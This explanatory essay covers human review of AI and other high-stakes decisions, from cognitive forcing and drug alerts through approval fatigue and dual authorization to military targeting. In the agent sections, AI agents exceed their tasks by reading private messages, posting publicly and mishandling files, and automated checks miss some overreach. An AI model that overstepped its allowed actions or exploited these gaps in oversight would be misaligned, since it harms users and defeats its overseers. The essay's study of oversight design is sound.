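Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who has settled on an answer too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether cognitive forcing would stop people from following a faulty AI.

Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The analysis covered 199 Americans recruited online. Each tried two versions of the system, with 12 scored meals in each.

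Three versions used cognitive forcing. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Two simpler versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. A sixth version had no AI.

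| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Even with forcing, people did much worse on those meals than those with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first judgment works better than simply waiting.

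Forcing also did not raise accuracy over all the meals. A rough calculation from the rounded averages in the table implies that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have made people more selective, since it raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by only about five where the AI was right. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. Forcing would still be worthwhile in a job where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

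People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. Differences in trust and preference were small and not significant. But people who trusted or liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who lets reviewers choose the interface they like best might therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors. It is also possible that people trusted the AI less because they had caught its mistakes.

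Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to test whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. A fully correct answer named both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts in choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The benefit was therefore more even than the paper's summary suggests.

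Twelve meals can't show whether people would still stop to think after a month. The participants also had little reason to resent the extra effort, whereas a reviewer with a queue of claims has to make up the lost time.

### Mixed results since 2021

Later findings are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

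How much a design demands of people may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, advises designers to prompt reflection without overwhelming people or disrupting their work.

The results may be mixed because forcing people to think helps only if they have relevant knowledge or evidence. Most people know roughly which foods are high in carbohydrates, and half of the participants without AI found the right ingredient on the meals the AI got wrong. Predicting violence is much harder, and another minute of thought may not give someone better evidence. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments also committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, but they had seen the picture only briefly, and most still deferred to the robot.

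*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If that holds for reviewers generally, a designer might reduce overreliance more by putting the relevant payslip next to the recommendation than by making the caseworker wait.

### A drug alert that delayed treatment

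The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who had prescribed both, but some clinicians still prescribed them together. Brian Strom and colleagues therefore tested a much stronger form of friction in a randomized trial published in 2010.

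The trial took place at two hospitals and included nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians. For half of them, the computer blocked any order that would combine the drugs and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. As Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, a clinician could get round the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times. The other half of the clinicians continued to get phone calls from pharmacists.

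The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the comparison group, the same was true of only 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert. At that rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the block accounts for roughly 85 additional successes.

But the block also delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four was harmed, but the university's review board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after six months. The board had at first questioned whether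 it was ethical to leave the comparison group without the alert.

It remains unclear whether the block did more good than harm. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, and Strom and Schinnar note that finding out how many patients bled after taking both drugs would require further review of medical records. The four delays might be acceptable if several of the avoided combinations would have caused serious bleeding, but probably not if most of those patients would have been fine under close monitoring.

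A near-total block largely replaces the judgment of the person handling the case with that of whoever wrote the rule. The people who wrote the rule knew more about this drug interaction than a tired resident might remember at night, but they had never seen the patient. The resident can override the rule only through the exception procedure, so a slow or confusing procedure can hurt people even when the rule is sensible. Similarly, when a bank freezes suspicious transfers, its customers' safety depends partly on how quickly someone with a genuine emergency can get the money released.

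Less drastic alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported that it improved too. But after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, surgical wound infections rose, which a study of prescribing alone would not have shown.

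### Habituation

The Pennsylvania alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect, though it still outperformed phone calls at the end. The decline looks like habituation, a weakening response to a repeated warning or prompt, but the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only about three or four times each on average. They may have been worn down by the other alerts in the system, or they may have learned how to get round this one.

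Habituation is a familiar problem in computer security. A browser warns that a website may be unsafe, the user clicks through, nothing bad happens, and the user is less attentive to the next warning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that repeated exposure can reduce attention to security warnings and that how warnings are presented also affects how people respond. Studies of Android users found that they gave limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

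Doctors behave similarly. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes extensive research showing that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem unimportant. The greater danger is that they will also override the important ones. Because of this concern, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined how physicians at a Japanese hospital responded to different grades of alert.

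People may ignore a warning because they have seen it so often that they no longer notice it, or because experience has taught them that it is usually wrong. Suppose a hospital's alert is right once in 200 times. A doctor who dismisses it without reading will usually be right, but will miss the rare alert that matters. Changing the alert's color or layout might help doctors who have stopped noticing it, but would do little for those who have learned that it is nearly always wrong. They will pay attention again only if the hospital removes most of the false alarms.

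### Approval fatigue with AI agents

AI agents can ask for permission far more often than a hospital computer issues warnings. Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many approval requests that they pay less attention to what they approve. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that checking each request defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

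In an earlier 2026 article, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These high rates don't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if harmful requests were rare. If two requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in 1,000, far more than the two a perfect reviewer would refuse, but the rate doesn't show whether the two harmful requests are among those 30.

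Planting a dangerous request is a better test. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have accumulated more prompts, so some of the difference may reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become. Even the early rate was very low, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure.

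People can do much better than this when the circumstances are favorable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through an imagined day. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the user's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and only about 6% of the required ones. But the requests were in plain language, unrequested actions were common, and the session took about 11 minutes. Programmers, by contrast, face cryptic commands all day, and hardly any of them are dangerous.

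Programmers' own accounts suggest that many pay closer attention to some permission requests than to others. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If these accounts are accurate, many programmers already select requests by risk, though informally and in a hurry. But people probably overstate how careful they are, so they may be less careful than they reported.

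Many users avoid the friction altogether. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written their own rules allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Even a safeguard that works well in an experiment gives no protection if it annoys people so much that they disable it.

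Attention also doesn't help if the request doesn't make clear what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also permits any code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often review fails. They do show that a longer pause sometimes wouldn't help a reviewer understand a cryptic command.

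### Proposals for agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents reduces the attention and skill it requires, and they also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agents on them, tired reviewers will reward plans that are easy to skim. The agents would then produce more such plans, which would make careless approval still easier. This is plausible, but they offer it as a warning and do not report that it has happened.

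Besides adding friction, they propose ways to use less of a person's attention. An agent could work freely within set limits and present its finished work for review as a whole. Software could check anything that needs no human judgment. Employers could enforce breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI to keep their skills.

They also suggest measuring whether review still works. If someone spends less and less time on each request but approves just as many, or takes no longer over complicated requests than simple ones, their attention may be fading. A more direct method is to plant known errors, or "canaries", and see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a break or retraining. Canaries have an advantage over approval rates because the employer knows which requests the reviewer should have refused. They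 might also keep reviewers alert, since someone who expects a planted error has more reason to look for one.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that the company records reading time can leave a request open without reading it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn how far to trust agents. They base their proposals on earlier research and do not test them on people who supervise agents.

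Commercial products don't yet offer much of this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Salerno and colleagues suggest that developers could make it clearer whether an action can be undone, and let users reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. They also warn against assuming that someone who has approved the same thing ten times wants it approved forever, because that person may just be tired.

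### Reviewing 20 requests instead of 1,000

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a day and two of them are harmful. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. If software picks out the 20 riskiest requests and lets the rest through, the reviewer needs ten minutes. The expected number of harmful requests caught is

2 × share of harmful requests shown × chance of catching each one shown

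Assume that an attentive reviewer catches 90% of the harmful requests they see and a tired one catches 10%.

| What the reviewer sees | Time | Harmful requests shown | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, attentive throughout | 500 minutes | 2 | 1.8 |
| All 1,000, tired | Up to 500 minutes | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 chosen by risk, both harmful ones included | 10 minutes | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 chosen by risk, one harmful one missed | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.9 |

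If the selection includes both harmful requests, the reviewer does as well as a perfectly attentive person reading all 1,000, in a fiftieth of the time. If it misses one, that request goes ahead unseen, however carefully the reviewer reads the 20 selected requests. Even so, the reviewer catches more on average than someone who reads all 1,000, unless that person would catch more than 45% of the harmful requests.

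Counting requests can be misleading, because the two may do very different amounts of harm. Suppose one would overwrite a scratch file, a harm of 1, and the other would wipe a customer database, a harm of 100. If only the first is selected for review, the reviewer prevents an expected harm of 0.9. The tired reviewer who sees everything prevents 10.1, because a 10% chance of saving the database prevents more expected harm than a 90% chance of saving the scratch file. So the selection has to be especially good at finding the worst cases, and its overall error rate doesn't show how well it finds them.

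Published error rates for such software are encouraging but not negligible. Claude Code's automated check blocks risky actions rather than passing them to a person, but it must also distinguish risky actions from safe ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In the later experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

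The example also assumes that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests, which Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt. One group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 60% among people who had to approve all 18 actions. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten may not have reduced fatigue much.

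A third group in the same experiment wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Overall they blocked only about 40%. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Some of the unrequested actions were also arguably welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which everyone in this group who was asked approved.

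Reviewers who have to check everything may not be able to do it properly. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly.

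A reviewer who sees only the selected requests will never find out what the selection misses. One remedy is to also review a random sample of the others. Reviewing twenty of the remaining 980 would take another ten minutes a day. If the selection misses one harmful request each day, the sample has about a 2% chance of including it, so it offers almost no protection that day. But over 50 days the reviewer would see about one such request on average, which would be evidence that the software was letting harmful actions through.

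## Dual authorization and second checks

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests still approves one in ten of them. The obvious remedy is dual authorization, a rule that an action needs the consent of two people. It is common where one person could do great damage. Two officers launch a missile, two bank employees release a large transfer, and two nurses check a child's morphine.

A second person can stop a colleague who intends harm or catch a colleague's honest mistake. Almost anyone who isn't involved in a theft can stop it by withholding a key, but catching a mistake takes someone who looks at the evidence and sees what the first person missed.

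### Two keys for a nuclear launch

The best-known two-person rule applies to US nuclear weapons. For Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos, a launch would go roughly like this:

1. The president orders an attack and confirms their identity with a code. Nobody else has to agree.
2. A military command centre sends the order to the launch crews as a coded message.
3. The two officers in a crew open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
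4. They take out a sealed envelope, compare the code inside with the code in the order, and must agree that the order is valid.
5. Each officer inserts a launch key, and they turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
6. A crew in another launch centre must do the same before the missiles launch.

The Air Force says the rule is meant to prevent one person from launching a weapon by accident or out of malice. It suits that purpose, since a rogue officer would need accomplices in two places. But the officers check only whether the order is genuine, and once the codes match, their procedures give them no say in whether the attack is wise. US officers must refuse plainly illegal orders, but a crew that sees only a valid code has almost no basis for refusing. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he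 could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

A company could use dual authorization by requiring two engineers to enter passwords before a coding agent deletes a database. That would stop one malicious or careless engineer from approving the deletion alone. But if both engineers confirm only that the request came from the agent, neither has checked whether anyone still needs the database.

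### Vasili Arkhipov on the B-59

The most famous story of an officer who withheld consent comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US destroyers tracked the submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Conditions on board were dreadful, and the crew had no contact with Moscow.

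In the usual telling, Captain Valentin Savitsky and the political officer believed that war had begun and prepared to fire the torpedo. On most submarines their agreement would have been enough. But Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be aboard, so they also needed his consent. He refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

Several details are disputed. The account of the captain's outburst comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on the submarine, who told it publicly decades later. In one version, Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after consulting both Arkhipov and the political officer, which differs from a vote of two against one. Other Soviet veterans have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. It is also uncertain whether any written rule gave Arkhipov a veto.

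Even without a veto, Arkhipov was well placed to object. He was Savitsky's equal in rank and responsible for the whole flotilla, and he could judge for himself whether the explosions were an attack or a signal. A Minuteman crew has neither the standing nor the information to object in this way. If the usual account is right, the safeguard also depended on luck, because Arkhipov could have sailed on one of the flotilla's other submarines.

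### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two people check the same decisions and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, the second checker cuts the share of errors missed from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

People's misses are rarely independent, because an error that fools one person is often hard for anyone to see. If each checker misses a share p of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

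P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means the two checkers' misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same errors. If each checker misses 10% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5% of errors. When one checker misses an error, the other misses it 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their misses were independent.

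Having a colleague can also make each person less careful. If each relaxes and misses 25% of errors, even independent checkers both miss 6.25%.

| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 6.25% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 15.6% |

In the last row, two people do worse than one careful person working alone, who misses 10% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this happens once each checker misses more than about 17%. Independent checkers can each miss up to about 32% before it happens.

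Dual authorization also blocks more harmless actions, because either person can refuse. If two independent reviewers each refuse 2% of harmless actions, together they block almost 4%. That increase may be acceptable if the second review cuts missed errors from 10% to 1%, but not if it cuts them only to 9%.

A shared AI recommendation raises the correlation even if the two reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a program correctly warns about 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and each reviewer misses only 5% of those. It calls the other ten safe, and each reviewer then misses 55%. Overall, each still misses 10% of harmful actions. But both miss

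0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

which is more than three times the 1% we would expect from independent reviewers, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Nearly all the errors that get past both reviewers are ones that the program called safe. The 55% is invented but not far-fetched, since most participants in Holbrook's drone experiments gave up their own answer when the robot disagreed.

An organization could withhold the program's recommendation from the second reviewer, who would probably miss more harmful actions without it. But if the first reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and the second misses 25% regardless of what the program recommended, together they miss only 2.5% (0.1 × 0.25). This less accurate reviewer is therefore more useful than a second one who sees the same advice. The benefit would be smaller if the cases the program gets wrong, such as blurred images, were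 also hard for people.

### When extra checkers backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that this could make the sites less secure and identified three ways in which extra protection can backfire.

Sagan described three ways that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an additional guard might be a traitor who knows how to get past the others. For reviewers, the common cause could be a shared AI recommendation, the same bad training or the same missing document. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the work. A caseworker may skim a file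 because a colleague will read it next, and the colleague may skim it because the caseworker has already read it. The third is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because the system seems safer. For example, a manager might halve the time allowed for each file once two people are checking it.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Because a simulation depends on its assumptions, this shows that extra guards could backfire, but not how often they do.

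Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more guards can also make a traitor easier to handle. A small force may not have enough people to keep two at every critical point, whereas a larger one can ensure that nobody is ever alone there. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Bunn's argument is convincing for traitors, who need to be alone, but it helps less with honest mistakes, because two loyal guards can believe the same false report.

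Giving people different tasks may reduce both shared errors and shirking. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an operator might monitor single outputs, an expert might review borderline cases, and developers might analyse the system's behaviour over time. A developer who studies thousands of decisions could notice a pattern of wrongly stopped claims that no caseworker would see in one file. Gaube and colleagues add that organizations must assign each task explicitly, because otherwise everyone may assume someone else is doing it.

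### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide better evidence about honest mistakes, because researchers can watch thousands of checks. In a study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney while they gave 5,140 doses of medication. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses independently. The policy barred nurses from sharing details of the medication before or during the check, and included a flow chart of who should do what.

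Nurses nearly always involved a colleague, but the check was independent for only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%) it was "primed", meaning one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The other 231 doses (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

The checks made no detectable difference to the number of errors. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so these figures include minor slips. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The potential severity of the errors did not clearly differ either. Nurses may have skipped the check mostly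 when a dose was simple, which would hide some of its benefit. The 36 independent checks were far too few to show whether independence would have helped.

Voluntary checks looked better. For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they did so 416 times. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Hardly any of these checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a specific doubt, which gave the colleague something to look for. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general.

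Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or A$2.7 million a year, which the hospital could have spent on other safeguards.

Second checks did better in an earlier simulation. Researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses, and seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found them, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single-check. The second nurse probably helped, though the groups were small and most of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. In some of those pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports a worse result under pressure. Nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step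 without noticing the error.

Nurses often have sensible reasons for not checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which draws on observation and interviews in children's units, calls the primed checks "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and the colleagues to do more, and they saw little point in recalculating a familiar dose. As one nurse said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose usually will still be right, but habituation makes the exceptions harder to notice.

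*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It also cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Reminders and training increased compliance in some studies, but there is still insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The review recommends requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to carry them out.

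Reviewers of AI recommendations could easily fall into primed checking. If a second caseworker opens a claim and reads "the program flagged this as fraud, and I agree", they know both the program's conclusion and a colleague's before they examine the claim. The agency's records will show two signatures whether or not the second check was independent.

### Replacing a second radiologist

The MASAI trial tested what happens when breast screening drops much of its second checking. Screening programmes such as Sweden's normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI, in which a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as AusDoc's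 *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a difference of about 11 women in groups of roughly 53,000.

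The trial narrowly showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, as it aimed to do. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers is too strong. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive, large or aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, but they present this as a description, not a tested result.

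AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. The published rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, or that doctors would have found them in time at the next screening. Finding the others earlier may have helped.

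ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the researchers' view that the results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where staff are scarce. That seems reasonable for programmes like Sweden's. The trial is also good evidence that a second human check isn't always worth its cost. However, the researchers did more than remove a check. They replaced the second radiologist on most mammograms with software that examined every image and could notice things the remaining radiologist had missed. They also kept two radiologists for the riskiest cases. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the help with detection.

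A benefits agency that dismissed its second caseworker and left the first with the same program as before would lose a check without replacing it. MASAI also did not test screening without any radiologist. Missed cancers usually become apparent eventually, so researchers could count the failures of both methods, which is often not possible in reviews of benefit claims.

### Two people to confirm a face

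Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems used in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, as will the Act's general duties for these systems.

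The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as an automated passport gate. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the requirement as disproportionate. How governments use this exception matters a great deal, because a false match may do the most harm when it leads to an arrest or a refusal of asylum.

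Article 14(5) does not require the second person to reach a view before learning what the first decided, although the word "separately" suggests independent checks. Under the Act's preamble, both people may come from the same organization, one may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. The Sydney hospital defined independence in far more detail but rarely achieved it.

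Face recognition also makes it likely that two checkers will make the same mistake. If the person in the footage isn't in the database, a search of a million faces may return the stranger who looks most like them, and both checkers can mistake that stranger for the person. A police force could reduce the problem by showing each checker several similar faces without indicating which one the software had chosen.

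### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, but the officials approve the weapon and not each attack. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast for people to handle.

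The directive also requires adequate training for operators and controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Senior officials can therefore reject a confusing display months before an operator has to rely on it in combat, perhaps with only twenty seconds to act. But at that stage they can't tell whether a particular truck will be carrying soldiers or a family. They may also share blind spots if they all rely on the same test report, much as two reviewers do when they see the same AI recommendation.

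It is unclear how much the Pentagon has used this review. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense discussed an earlier official statement that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, recorded in AGORA, has since added a requirement to report such waivers.

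The update that the White House ordered in 2026 could change these rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the presidential memorandum, dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year afterward. The deadline passed in early September, but it is uncertain whether a new version has taken effect. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules for AI and autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Yearly reviews could help the directive keep up with new weapons, but they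 will also give officials a regular opportunity to drop approvals that delay those weapons.

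## Review when decisions come fast and in bulk

Senior officials approve an autonomous weapon once, but in a large air campaign someone may have to approve a thousand targets in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer who never slept would have about 86 seconds for each. Half an hour each would take 500 person-hours, which means about 21 reviewers at work around the clock, or 63 people in eight-hour shifts. If N decisions arrive each day and each needs t hours of attention, then

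reviewers at work at any moment = N × t / 24

| Decisions per day | Time for each with one reviewer | Reviewers needed around the clock for half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 288 seconds | 6 |
| 500 | 173 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 104 |

Some organizations work at these rates. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war against Iran in February 2026, and after three weeks it settled into 300 to 500 a day, according to an estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The American health insurer Cigna denied about 5,000 claims a day for two months in 2022.

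Twenty-one reviewers is not many for a large army, so a shortage of review time often results from a staffing decision. But the right people can be hard to find. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI targeting, said he could barely fill targeting jobs as early as 2017. The arithmetic also depends on review happening on the day of the decision. An army can review a bridge as a target months before bombing it, then check whether anything has changed since.

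### Lavender's 20 seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war, and that the army began relying on it after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

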